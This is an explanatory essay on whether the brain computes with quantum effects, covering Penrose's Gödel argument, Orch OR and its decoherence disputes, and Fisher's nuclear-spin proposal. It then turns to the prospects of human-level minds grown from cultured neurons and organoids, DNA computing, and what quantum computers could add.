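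## Does the brain itself compute with quantum effects?

In his forecast, Bostrom assumed that quantum effects don't matter for modelling the brain at a high level, because he found the opposite view implausible. If he was wrong, estimates of R based on nerve signals could be far too low. People who think he was wrong make two very different claims.

One possibility is that the brain is a quantum computer. If so, an ordinary computer could still simulate it, but might need so many more steps that only quantum hardware could do it in practice.

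The other possibility is that the brain does something no computer can do, quantum or not, however fast it runs. In that case R is undefined, and the hardware argument fails at its first step. Engineers might still match human abilities by some other method, but they couldn't use the brain's speed to estimate when.

### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

Penrose, a mathematical physicist at Oxford, makes the stronger claim. He set out his case in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), developing an argument that the philosopher J. R. Lucas had published in 1961.

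It starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. Take any fixed set of axioms and rules that a computer could apply and that covers basic arithmetic. Gödel showed how to write a statement about numbers that amounts to "these rules cannot prove this statement". If the rules never lead to a contradiction, they can't prove the statement, so it is true. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose a program F captures everything that a mathematician could ever recognise as proved.
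2. F has a Gödel statement, G, which F can't prove.
3. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
4. So F doesn't capture everything the mathematician can recognise, whichever program F is.

Most critics attack line 3. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if F is consistent (free of contradictions), and F can prove this too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician must also know that F is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960, before Lucas's paper appeared. If F were a program describing a human brain, nobody could tell whether it was consistent just by looking at it. The argument therefore leaves open the possibility that people are machines that can't establish that their own program is consistent.

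People may not reason consistently anyway. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years building a foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that it contained a contradiction. Penrose answers that mathematicians find and correct such mistakes, so we should judge them by what they would accept after enough care. But a program can also make and correct mistakes.

In 1994 Penrose gave a version that relies on mathematicians knowing their own reasoning is sound, rather than on their checking F. The philosopher David Chalmers replied that a reasoner who is certain of her own soundness runs into a contradiction whether or not she is a machine. If so, the faulty assumption is that certainty, and the argument shows nothing about machines. Few logicians accept either version.

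If Penrose were right, quantum computers couldn't reproduce human understanding either, since ordinary computers can work out anything quantum computers can. He therefore needs a physical process that no computer can simulate, and he looked for it in the unfinished theory of quantum gravity. Lloyd and Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*, point out that nobody knows of any physical structure that a quantum computer couldn't, in principle, simulate efficiently.

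### Microtubules

Hameroff, an anaesthetist at the University of Arizona, suggested where in the brain such a process might take place. Microtubules are hollow protein tubes about 24 nanometres across that help cells keep their shape. Their walls consist of 13 columns of a protein called tubulin. Penrose and Hameroff's theory, orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), works like this:

1. A tubulin can change between two shapes. In a superposition, it has a quantum weight for each shape, as a qubit has for 0 and 1.
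2. Many tubulins enter a joint superposition and carry out a quantum computation.
3. The two shapes put the protein's mass in slightly different places. Mass bends space and time, so the superposition includes two slightly different geometries. Penrose proposes that such a state is unstable and collapses by itself after about ħ/E seconds, where E is the gravitational energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass.
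4. The collapse leaves each tubulin with one definite shape, which affects how the neuron behaves. The process that no computer can simulate would come in here.

*Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, a defence of the theory by Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, gives an example in which a billion tubulins collapse after half a second. About a thousand neurons would supply that many if a tenth of the tubulin in each took part. A larger group would collapse sooner.

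Half a second corresponds to an energy E of 2 × 10^-34 joules. The energy of random heat motion at body temperature, kT, is about 20 trillion times larger. Penrose's collapse can have an effect only if it happens before the surroundings destroy the superposition.

Physicists have begun to test gravitational collapse outside biology. Some versions of the idea predict that matter constantly gives off faint radiation. Sandro Donadi and colleagues looked for this radiation with a germanium detector under Italy's Gran Sasso mountain. Their results, reported in 2020, rule out the simplest version, but more complicated versions remain possible.

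### How long a superposition could last

Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how quickly the surroundings would cause decoherence, the loss of interference between the possibilities in a superposition. He gives the example of a tiny grain in a jar of water, in a superposition of two places a centimetre apart. The first water molecule to hit the grain moves off differently depending on where the grain was, so the molecule's motion records the grain's position. After that, the two possibilities can no longer interfere, and the grain behaves like an ordinary object in one place or the other.

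He applied the same reasoning to a neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing.

1. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions (charged atoms) cross its membrane, which is roughly 10 nanometres thick. In the superposition, each of these ions would be on both sides.
2. Anything that collides with one of the ions picks up a record of which side it was on. A single collision is enough.
3. One ion alone would stay in superposition for about 10^-14 seconds.
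4. With a million ions, the first such collision comes a million times sooner, after about 10^-20 seconds.

A neuron takes 10^-4 to 10^-3 seconds to fire, at least 10^16 times longer than the superposition would last.

For microtubules, Tegmark considered a kink, a moving boundary between tubulins whose electric charge is arranged in opposite directions. The kink carries about a thousand elementary charges, and its pull on a nearby ion depends on its position. The nearest ion alone would destroy a superposition of two positions in about 10^-13 seconds, long before the kink could travel along a short microtubule, which takes 5 × 10^-7 seconds. The kink too would therefore behave like an ordinary object.

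Hagan and colleagues accept the result for firing neurons, which Orch OR doesn't put into superposition. They object that the theory doesn't involve kinks either, and they changed three things in the microtubule calculation:

- Tegmark assumed that the two positions are at least 24 nanometres apart. In Orch OR, each atomic nucleus is displaced only by about its own width, which is some ten million times less.
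- They treated tubulin as an electric dipole, with positive and negative charge slightly separated, because nearby ions cancel much of its net charge.
- They allowed for the way water weakens electric forces.

The superposition then lasts 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds. They add that a gel of the protein actin and layers of ordered water might keep the ions that disturb it farther from the microtubules, so that it would last 10^-2 to 10^-1 seconds. The gel would later dissolve to release the result.

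They also argue that Tegmark's formula must be wrong, because it makes superpositions last longer as the temperature rises, whereas real ones last longer in the cold. Rosa and Faber answer this objection in *Quantum Models of Mind*. Tegmark's formula assumes that each surrounding ion has a fairly well-defined position, which is true at body temperature. Near absolute zero the ions' positions spread out, and a different formula applies, in which superpositions last longer as the temperature falls.

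| Calculation | What is in superposition | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | a neuron firing and not firing | 10^-20 to 10^-19 |
| Rosa and Faber | a microtubule, treated as a dipole | 10^-16 |
| Tegmark | a kink in a microtubule | 10^-13 |
| Rosa and Faber | a microtubule, treated as a charge | 10^-9 |
| Hagan and colleagues | tubulin shapes | 10^-5 to 10^-4 |
| Hagan and colleagues | tubulin shapes, shielded by gel | 10^-2 to 10^-1 |

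The figures for microtubules span fifteen orders of magnitude, mainly because the calculations assume different things are in superposition. Tegmark's 10^-13 seconds doesn't refute Orch OR by itself, since it describes a different model. But Hagan and colleagues' revised figure depends almost entirely on assuming a tiny displacement. When Rosa and Faber used a displacement like Tegmark's in the same formula, they got 10^-10 seconds.

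The right distance is uncertain even within Orch OR. Hameroff and Penrose assumed that when a tubulin changes shape, it moves by about a tenth of the radius of one of its two halves, or roughly 0.2 nanometres. That is nearly 100,000 times the width of a nucleus. The time is inversely proportional to the distance, so using 0.2 nanometres would cut the time to around 10^-9 seconds.

Another problem is that Hagan and colleagues used the electric dipole of a single tubulin, while the theory needs about a billion tubulins in one joint superposition. If the surroundings record the state of any one of them, the whole superposition is lost, just as a collision with any one of a million ions was enough in Tegmark's neuron. A billion tubulins should therefore lose their superposition much sooner than one, unless the shielding is nearly perfect. Nobody has shown that actin gel provides such shielding.

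Tegmark also argues more generally that if conscious experiences correspond to patterns of firing neurons, any quantum system that communicates with those neurons will decohere too. This makes a lasting superposition of thoughts very unlikely. It doesn't exclude a quantum computation that stays isolated from the neurons until it passes on its result, because every quantum computer also ends with a measurement.

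Rosa and Faber conclude that Orch OR is incompatible with decoherence, but they don't rule out a quantum brain. They suggest that energy from the cell's metabolism might keep molecules vibrating in step for a while, until ordinary decoherence, rather than gravity, ends the superposition. They acknowledge that this would mean giving up Penrose's claim that the mind goes beyond computation.

### Quantum effects without quantum computing

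All chemistry depends on quantum mechanics, so in a trivial sense every brain process is quantum. Some senses also respond to single quanta, as when cells in the retina detect individual photons. Quantum computing needs much more than this, because many qubits have to stay in a joint state until the wrong answers have cancelled out.

Some theories of mind use quantum mechanics without claiming that the brain is a quantum computer. *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), a reply to Tegmark that reuses his title, defends a theory in which mind acts on brain through effects that survive decoherence. It says explicitly that these are not the effects used in quantum computing. Such a theory gives no reason to change R.

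The most discussed recent evidence concerns tryptophan, a building block of proteins that absorbs ultraviolet light and re-emits some of it. In *Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures*, Babcock, Montes-Cabrera and colleagues (2024) measured the share of absorbed photons that tubulin from pig brains re-emitted. They tested tubulin both as separate molecules and as microtubules about two micrometres long, and averaged the results from five fresh solutions of each. Tryptophan accounts for only about half of the light that tubulin absorbs, so they also calculated the share re-emitted for tryptophan alone.

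| Sample | Yield from all absorbed light | Yield for tryptophan alone |
|---|---|---|
| Free tryptophan | 12.4% | 12.4% |
| Separate tubulins | 6.8% | 10.6% |
| Microtubules | 10.3–12.0% | 15.7–19.5% |

(The ranges reflect uncertainty about how much light the microtubules scattered instead of absorbing.)

The researchers had predicted an increase from superradiance, a quantum effect in which n molecules share the energy of one photon and can emit it up to n times as fast as one molecule. Faster emission leaves less time for the energy to turn into heat. If the rate of heat loss stayed the same, the rise from 10.6% means that tryptophan emits, on average, about 1.6 to 2 times as fast in microtubules as in separate tubulins.

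This fits the prediction but doesn't prove it. Babcock and colleagues note that tryptophan's yield varies from a tenth of its value in water to nearly three times that value, depending on the protein around it. A change in each tryptophan's surroundings when tubulins assemble might therefore produce a similar result. Babcock and colleagues also modelled bundles of microtubules like those in nerve fibres, and centrioles, which are barrels of 27 microtubules, but measured neither.

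Even if the explanation is right, superradiance of this kind isn't a quantum speedup. When n molecules share one photon, the state has only n weights, one for each molecule that might hold the energy, whereas a quantum computer with n qubits can use 2^n. Babcock and colleagues used ordinary computers to calculate the states of a centriole with 112,320 tryptophans, which would have been impossible if each tryptophan had acted as a qubit in a general quantum computation.

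Another experiment measured how far absorbed energy travels through a microtubule. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* reports a distance of 6.64 nanometres. This is further than the standard theory of energy transfer predicts, but only about the size of one tubulin. Neither experiment observed a superposition of tubulin shapes. *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* argues that the evidence now justifies trying to measure quantum coherence in microtubules directly.

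### Anaesthetics

Anaesthetic gases suppress consciousness but leave much of the brain's other activity running, so Hameroff has long treated them as a clue to how consciousness arises. Hagan and colleagues say that these gases disturb weak quantum forces inside pockets in brain proteins. If one of those proteins is tubulin, which microtubules are made of, protecting microtubules should make anaesthesia less effective.

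In 2024 Sana Khan and colleagues at Wellesley College reported a test of this in rats. They injected the rats with either epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules, or an inactive solution. They then gave them the anaesthetic isoflurane and timed how long each rat took to lose the reflex that turns it back onto its feet. Rats given epothilone B took 69 seconds longer on average, a difference of almost two standard deviations.

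The result suggests that microtubules are involved in how isoflurane works. It is little evidence of quantum computing, because microtubules also carry supplies along nerve fibres and support the cell's structure, so stabilising them could affect a neuron through ordinary chemistry. To favour Orch OR over a chemical explanation, an experiment would have to detect a quantum state in the microtubules and show that altering it changes how the neurons fire.

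### Nuclear spins

The physicist Matthew Fisher, of the University of California, Santa Barbara, proposed a better-protected kind of qubit in 2015. Atomic nuclei can have a property called spin, which makes them behave like tiny magnets. Phosphorus nuclei hardly respond to electric fields, so the electrical disturbances in Tegmark's calculation would barely affect their spins. In Fisher's proposal:

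1. An enzyme splits a molecule containing two phosphates, leaving the spins of the two phosphorus nuclei in a joint quantum state.
2. The phosphates join calcium in small clusters called Posner molecules, each with nine calcium atoms and six phosphates, which protect the spins.
3. Clusters carrying linked spins enter different neurons. Their spins influence whether clusters bind together and break up.
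4. A cluster that breaks up releases calcium, which makes a neuron release its chemical signals. Neurons far apart could then fire in a coordinated way.

Fisher estimated that the joint states could last for many hours. In 2018 Thomas Player and Peter Hore calculated an upper limit of 37 minutes and argued that the real figure was probably much lower. Later simulations by Shivang Agarwal and colleagues gave lifetimes of less than a second for Posner molecules, but hundreds of seconds for smaller calcium phosphate clusters. Even a tenth of a second would be long compared with the time a neuron takes to fire, so decoherence is a weaker objection to Fisher's proposal than to Orch OR. The rest of his proposal is unproven, because nobody has observed linked spins in living neurons or shown that they affect firing.

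An experiment with the anaesthetic xenon gives some indirect support for a role of nuclear spin. In 2018 Na Li and colleagues found that mice needed concentrations about 40% higher to be anaesthetised when the xenon atoms had nuclear spin than when they didn't, although the two kinds of xenon are chemically almost identical. But spin can also change the outcome of some ordinary chemical reactions, which would be a quantum effect in the brain without being a quantum computation.

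People also show no special talent for problems such as factoring, where quantum computers do best. This is only weak evidence against a quantum brain, since natural selection would not have favored using quantum computation for factoring.

### Kurian's estimate for all life

Philip Kurian, one of the scientists behind the tryptophan experiment, has used it to argue that life computes far more than anyone thought. In *Computational capacity of life in relation to the universe* (2025), he starts from the energy of an ultraviolet photon. The Margolus-Levitin bound allows a system with that much energy about 10^15 operations per second. Kurian puts the actual maximum for protein fibres at about 10^13, compared with 10^3 for a firing neuron. He bases the fibre estimate on calculations and on measurements of how briefly the fibres stay excited.

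Kurian then extends the estimate to all plants, animals, fungi and other organisms with complex cells, which together contain about 465 billion tonnes of carbon. Assuming a billionth of a gram and 100 fibres per cell, he gets about 10^41 operations per second. He concludes that life can have performed at most about 10^60 operations over the Earth's history. This is the square root of 10^120, which *Computational capacity of the universe*, by Lloyd, gives as the most operations the whole universe can have performed. However, Kurian's own factors multiply to about 7 × 10^58, so the match is looser than 10^60 suggests.

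The underlying measurements are of how protein fibres absorb and emit light in the laboratory. Kurian infers that fibres throughout living cells do the same, assumes that each emission counts as a logical operation, and treats the fastest possible rate as life's computing capacity. None of this shows that a cell uses the light to process information.

If each operation needs a new ultraviolet photon, living things could not get enough energy to compute at anything near the maximum rate. At that rate, all life together would need 7 × 10^22 watts, about 400,000 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Kurian allows 1,000 fibres per nerve fibre, so a brain of 10^11 neurons could perform 10^27 operations per second, or a thousand yottaflops if each counted as a FLOP. That brain would need 700 megawatts, three-quarters of what Colossus 2's computers draw, while a real brain runs on 20 watts.

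Lloyd and Reilly tried to verify Kurian's results and got very different numbers. They counted every chemical bond that living things make or break as one operation, and estimated the total from the energy that life captures from sunlight. This gives 10^33 to 10^35 operations per second for all life and 10^50 to 10^52 over its history, at least a hundred million times fewer than Kurian's limit. For the brain, they counted the signalling molecules that bind at synapses:

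10^11 neurons × 10 firings per second × 1,000 synapses × 10,000 molecules = 10^19 per second.

Any such total depends on what one counts. *Morphological computational capacity of Physarum polycephalum* (2025) applies the Margolus-Levitin bound to a slime mould, a single giant cell with no neurons. The limit differs for each form of energy considered, including the energy in the mould's flowing fluid, in its chemical fuel and in the light it could absorb.

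A computer doesn't have to reproduce every one of these events to do what a brain does, because the thousands of molecules released at a synapse together deliver roughly one signal. When Lloyd and Reilly count firings of neurons or synapses instead of molecules, their figure for the brain falls to between 10^15 and 10^18 operations per second, which overlaps the estimates forecasters use for R.

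## Could a human-level mind run on living cells, and would quantum computers change that?

Every human-level mind so far has run on living cells, so it is physically and biologically possible. A brain uses about 20 watts. One H100 draws as much power as 35 brains, and the computers at Colossus 2 draw as much as 47 million brains. Neurons also strengthen, weaken and rewire their own connections, so they can learn even though nobody knows how to write their learning rules as a program. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence allowed it to run on "cultured cortical tissue".

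No one yet knows whether engineers could grow a human-level mind outside a body. So far they have grown thin layers and small balls of neurons that learn very simple tasks.

### How neurons in a dish play a game

A biological computer of this kind consists of neurons growing on an electrode array, a chip with many small metal contacts. The neurons usually come from adult skin or blood cells, which biologists turn first into stem cells and then into nerve cells. Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Neurocomputation*, divide its operation into four stages:

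1. An ordinary computer encodes the state of the task as electrical pulses, for example by sending faster pulses for a larger number.
2. The neurons react to the pulses and to one another.
3. Electrodes record the spikes, the brief voltage changes when neurons fire. The computer counts them in several regions and takes the most active region as the chosen action.
4. The computer sends more pulses as feedback, in a pattern that depends on how well the action worked.

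The idea is over twenty years old. According to *Emerging brain organoids*, Shahaf and Marom reported that cultured rat neurons could learn to respond to a stimulus in a particular way. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* describes later cultures that controlled robots, a simulated animal, and the pitch and roll of a simulated aircraft.

The best-known experiment is DishBrain, from the Australian company Cortical Labs and several universities. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, connected about 800,000 mouse cells or a million human ones to a one-paddle version of the arcade game Pong. Eight electrodes signalled where the ball was, and activity in other regions moved the paddle up or down. All the electrodes gave the same short burst of pulses after a hit, and the cells got four seconds of random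 pulses after a miss. The researchers expected the cells to change their activity to avoid unpredictable input, as one theory of the brain suggests.

The researchers compared the cultures with electrodes without cells, cells that received no information about the ball, and a paddle controlled by random numbers. Over 399 sessions, only the cultures that received information about the ball hit it more often in the last 15 minutes than in the first five. In a second experiment, a miss was followed either by silence instead of random pulses or by the ball bouncing back as if nothing had happened, and neither version produced a significant improvement. These results are good evidence that both the cells and the feedback mattered.

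But the effect was modest. The human cells started out playing worse than the empty electrodes, so part of their improvement was recovery from a bad start. By the end, their average rally was longer than in any control, but they did not have significantly more rallies of over three hits than the empty electrodes did. The cultures also seemed to relearn the game in each new session.

### What counts as learning?

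Kagan and colleagues mention a simpler explanation than the cultures avoiding surprise. Regular pulses may stabilise the connections that led to a hit, while random pulses disrupt those that led to a miss. An engineer would still call this learning, because feedback improves the behaviour, but it requires no understanding of the game. Their claim of sentience is also weaker than it sounds, since they define sentience as responding to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. In 2023, Fuat Balcı and other neuroscientists objected in the same journal to calling the cultures intelligent or sentient.

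In 2023, Feng Guo's group at Indiana University described Brainoware, which uses a human brain organoid (a small ball of tissue grown from stem cells) as what engineers call a reservoir. The organoid turns each input into a complicated pattern of firing, and Guo explains that an ordinary computer learns to interpret the pattern. *Real-time sensing-integrated organoid-on-a-chip platforms* reports that the system's accuracy at recognising speakers by their vowels rose from about 51% to 78% after several rounds of stimulation. According to *Advanced Brain-on-a-Chip for Wetware Computing*, it also predicted a chaotic equation with a regression score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect.

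The rise in accuracy suggests that the organoid itself changed. But the tissue and the software together produced the 78% accuracy, and a reservoir doesn't have to be alive. In 2003, two researchers used ripples in a tank of water as a reservoir to distinguish the spoken words "zero" and "one". To show what the neurons contribute, an experiment has to compare them with a non-living reservoir that feeds the same software.

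Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues tested feedback on organoids more directly in a study at the University of California, Santa Cruz, *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*. They gave mouse organoids the cart-pole task, in which a cart must keep moving to hold a pole upright. When a series of attempts went worse than the recent average, an algorithm chose neurons to stimulate. The organoids reached good control in 46% of test cycles with stimulation chosen by the algorithm and in 4.5% with random stimulation, according to UC Santa Cruz (2026). Part of the skill came from the algorithm, and the improvement disappeared after about 45 minutes of rest, as Jacobs reports in *Lab-grown brain tissue successfully solves a classic AI training problem*.

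Zhou and colleagues at Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute ran the largest search for good training conditions. Their cultures steered a simulated animal towards food on a six-by-six grid. A sensor signalled only whether the smell was strongest to the left, straight ahead, or to the right or behind. In more than 4,000 hours of experiments, the team tried 1,296 combinations of pulse strength, rate and timing on 26 cultures and found 12 combinations that produced consistent learning.

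In the best 1% of results, the cells' action matched the signal 39% of the time in the first of five episodes and 53% in the last, compared with 33% by chance. Electrodes without cells showed almost no improvement. Selecting the best 1% afterwards overstates how well the cells usually do, and in the best 10% the rise was only from 35% to 42%. But the team also tried the successful settings on other cultures and found learning again, so luck probably doesn't explain the result.

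The researchers also compared the cells with a small artificial neural network, which they tuned by testing about 9,500 settings. The network needed at least four times as many episodes to match the cells. This supports the claim that neurons can learn from few examples, but the cells were slow. At the best settings, each move with its feedback took 6 to 12 seconds, so 150 moves took at least a quarter of an hour. An ordinary computer could run 600 moves of such a small network in about a second. A program with three fixed rules (turn left, go straight or turn right, depending on the sensor reading) could follow the smell without learning.

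### Living computers for sale

Cortical Labs now sells the CL1, a box with about 200,000 human neurons, 59 electrodes and a life-support system. Jacobs's *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom* reports that it costs $35,000, or $20,000 per unit in a rack, and that the neurons live for up to six months. An independent programmer trained one to play the 1993 shooting game Doom. Brett Kagan of Cortical Labs said it played like a beginner who had never seen a computer, according to Lidovky.cz's *Lidské mozkové buňky ve zkumavce se naučily slavnou videohru Doom*. FinalSpark, a Swiss company, gives researchers access to brain organoids over the internet.

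Yeni Akit's *Bilim insanları peşine düştü... İnsanların yerini yapay zeka alacak!* reports that only about 40 customers own a CL1 or pay for remote access, while 4,000 are on a waiting list. A group at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln trained a CL1 to play Mario Kart. Using the neurons as a reservoir cut training from a few days to a few minutes. In unpublished work, the group says the system retained what it had learned about the game after training on other tasks. If training changed only the software that reads the neurons, what the system learned may be stored in an ordinary computer file rather than in the cells.

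In August 2026 a rack of CL1s began operating at the National University of Singapore's medical school. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) reports that it has 16 million neurons. Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026) reports 20 units of about 200,000 neurons each, or 4 million in total. The larger figure would require 800,000 neurons per unit, the number in DishBrain. In November the CL1's maker linked 15 units into a system called HIVE, in which separate groups of neurons work on different parts of a problem. Edwards (2026), in *Makers of world's first biological computer combine 15 living computers*, reports early signs that HIVE could beat conventional AI at certain tasks. Combining tissue has helped other researchers too. McRae (2026), in *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs*, reports that human organoids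 recognised Braille characters with up to 83% accuracy when a computer pooled their responses.

Cortical Labs advertises that its neurons need little energy and little training data. Experiments with simple games give some support to the claim about training data, but Nexithon Technologies found no published benchmark for the claim about energy. Zhou and colleagues measured 67 CL1s and found a median power of 22.7 watts, slightly more than a whole human brain uses. Nearly all of it must go to pumps, heating and electronics, because 200,000 neurons would need about 50 millionths of a watt if they used power at the same rate as neurons in the brain. The team argues that comparing FLOP per watt would be meaningless until someone works out how much computing the cells do.

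### The distance to a human brain

According to ScienceAlert, a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 100,000 times as many as DishBrain. Closing that gap would take about 17 doublings, but the number of neurons per device isn't currently doubling, and the CL1 has only a quarter as many cells as DishBrain.

Matching the human brain's 86 billion neurons would take 430,000 CL1s, at 200,000 neurons each. They would cost $8.6 billion at the rack price and draw almost 10 megawatts. Nobody would build a brain this way, because a larger piece of tissue could share pumps and heaters. But the brain's low power use depends on a body that supplies it efficiently, and an artificial support system would have to be nearly as efficient to keep that advantage.

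Size is the first difficulty. Oxygen spreads only a fraction of a millimetre into dense tissue before the cells use it up, so the centre of a large organoid dies. A brain avoids this because blood vessels run through it. Bioengineers are trying to grow vessels in organoids, but a human brain has about 2.5 million times the volume of a ball of tissue a millimetre across. They could keep many small organoids instead, but would then need electrodes and wires in place of the nerve fibres that connect distant parts of a brain.

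The CL1 has one electrode for every 3,400 neurons. At that ratio, a human brain would need 25 million electrodes. *Real-time sensing-integrated organoid-on-a-chip platforms* notes that flat, rigid arrays also reach only the neurons on an organoid's surface. These limits may matter less if the tissue organises itself. A person learns about the visible world through roughly a million nerve fibres from each eye, with no access to individual neurons deeper in the brain. An artificial brain made of living cells could also work with far fewer electrodes than neurons, but only if it had the right internal structure.

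That structure is probably the hardest part. Bostrom wrote that, besides fast enough hardware, copying how the brain works would require learning rules, a suitable initial architecture and a rich flow of sensory input. Living neurons already have the learning rules, and cameras and microphones could provide the input if the electrodes could pass on enough of it. But a random layer of cells lacks the initial architecture that genes and development give a newborn's brain. In DishBrain, cultures whose activity was too uneven across the array did no better than the controls.

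Organoids have some advantage here. *Moral considerability of brain organoids from the perspective of computational architecture* cites recordings of complex, organised activity in organoids without outside stimulation, which suggests that part of the brain's organisation develops without experience. Biologists can also guide stem cells to form tissue like the cortex, the midbrain or the hippocampus. Nobody has shown how to join these tissues into a system that works like a whole brain. Bostrom warned that the task would be unexpectedly hard if each mental ability depended on its own complicated inborn wiring.

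Another obstacle is the cells' short lifetime. Neurons in a CL1 last six months, and Zhou and colleagues' neurons took about 90 days just to mature. *Model systems for emulating human tissue and physiology in psychiatric research* reports that organoids show extensive electrical activity and insulated nerve fibres by 12 months. A twenty-year human education would span the lifetimes of forty CL1 cultures. When a culture dies, whatever it had learned is lost, because no one can read out its connections and recreate them in new cells. A company can copy a trained AI model to a million chips, but it would have to train each biological mind separately.

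Cultures also differ from one another. *Functional Neural Networks in Human Brain Organoids* explains that guided growth methods reduce the variation between batches of organoids, but Zhou and colleagues still had to test every setting on several cultures at once and average the scores. Even if all these problems were solved, a mind made of living cells would still think at about human speed, because its signals would travel along the same kind of nerve fibre.

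### Timetables and ethics

In 2022 Kagan and colleagues wrote that a general biological intelligence might in theory arrive before artificial general intelligence because living systems are efficient, though they gave no date. Since then, conventional AI has advanced from GPT-4 to models that complete tasks that take many hours, while cultured neurons have gone from playing Pong to playing Doom poorly. Biological intelligence now looks much less likely to arrive first.

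Other researchers are more cautious. Thomas Hartung of Johns Hopkins University, whose team coined the term "organoid intelligence", said in 2023 that building something comparable to any type of computer would take decades. His colleague Lena Smirnova called the short-term memory in the cart-pole study a very good step towards the long-term memory that organoids still need, according to Science News' *Clumps of mouse brain cells can learn to play a virtual game*. David Haussler, who took part in that study, says the aim is to understand the brain and treat its diseases, not to replace computers.

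Ethical limits would tighten as the technology improved. The mouse organoids were far too simple for thought or sentience, according to ScienceAlert, so researchers can discard them freely. *Moral considerability of brain organoids from the perspective of computational architecture* proposes judging organoids by how their networks process information, rather than by how much they resemble a brain. By either standard, tissue capable of human-level thought would have a strong claim to protection. Its makers might not be allowed to punish it with noise, repeat a failed experiment thousands of times or let it die after six months. Developing AI takes much trial and error, so such rules could stop the work well before biological limits did.

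### Computing with DNA

Another kind of computer uses the molecules of living cells instead of neurons. In 1994 the computer scientist Leonard Adleman encoded a map of seven points in DNA strands, which joined up at random in a test tube. He then filtered out every strand that didn't describe a route through each point exactly once. He estimated that a joule could power about 2 × 10^19 joinings. Each would use about 5 × 10^-20 joules, which is about 17 times the Landauer limit and millions of times less than an H100 uses for an 8-bit operation.

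Trillions of DNA strands can react at once, so the total rate can be enormous, but each step is slow. Adleman's filtering took seven days. The amount of DNA needed also grows exponentially with the size of such a search. Takahashi notes that reversible molecular processes could in principle go below the Landauer limit, but says it is uncertain when such devices would be available. Neurons and chips suit a mind much better than DNA computing does, because a mind needs long chains of steps that depend on one another.

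### What quantum computers could add

Quantum computers could help biologists mainly by simulating molecules. The table applies this to each obstacle.

| Obstacle | Possible quantum contribution | What biologists would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Blood supply | simulating molecules that make vessels grow | a working network of vessels |
| Lifetime | simulating drugs that protect neurons | a way to keep what dying cells had learned |
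| Reading and writing | simulating better electrode materials | millions of contacts deep in soft tissue |
| Inherited structure | none known | knowledge of how genes and development wire a brain |
| Reproducibility | simulating chemicals that guide growth | control over how each batch develops |
| Training | none known | a method that works beyond simple games |

Even the contributions in the table may be small. Quantum simulation should help most with strongly interacting electrons, but whether a growth factor or drug works in tissue usually depends more on how large, flexible molecules fit together in water and on what the cells do next. An accurate simulation of one molecule doesn't predict how a ball of tissue will develop over a year, so biologists would still have to grow the tissue to find out.

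Quantum search doesn't shorten those experiments either. Grover's method would need only about 28 checks to find one good setting among Zhou and colleagues' 1,296, but it has to check the settings in superposition, and a living culture can try only one at a time. A quantum computer could search a simulation of the culture instead, but building an accurate enough simulation would already solve most of the problem.

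Connecting the tissue directly to a quantum processor wouldn't help in any known way, because electrodes record ordinary voltages. Spikes would reach the processor as ordinary bits, and its answers would return as ordinary pulses, so the tissue would be using the quantum computer as a remote tool, as any laptop can. A CL1 has 59 electrodes, each recording at most about a thousand spikes a second, so it could send the processor only about 59,000 bits a second. Temperature is a less basic problem. Superconducting processors work at a few hundredths of a degree above absolute zero and neurons need about 310 kelvin, but engineers could link the two with a cable, or use trapped ions or atoms, which don't require the whole machine to be so cold.

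Quantum sensors are more promising. Physicists have used flaws in diamond, whose quantum state responds to magnetic fields, to detect single neurons firing in a marine worm. Better versions might detect activity that electrodes miss, though they would not make the tissue a quantum computer.

The case for a direct connection would be stronger if experiments showed that neurons use quantum states and that the tissue does worse at a task without them. Engineers would then have to transfer such a state to a quantum processor without measuring it. The decisive test would be whether the tissue did better with this link than with a link to an ordinary computer.
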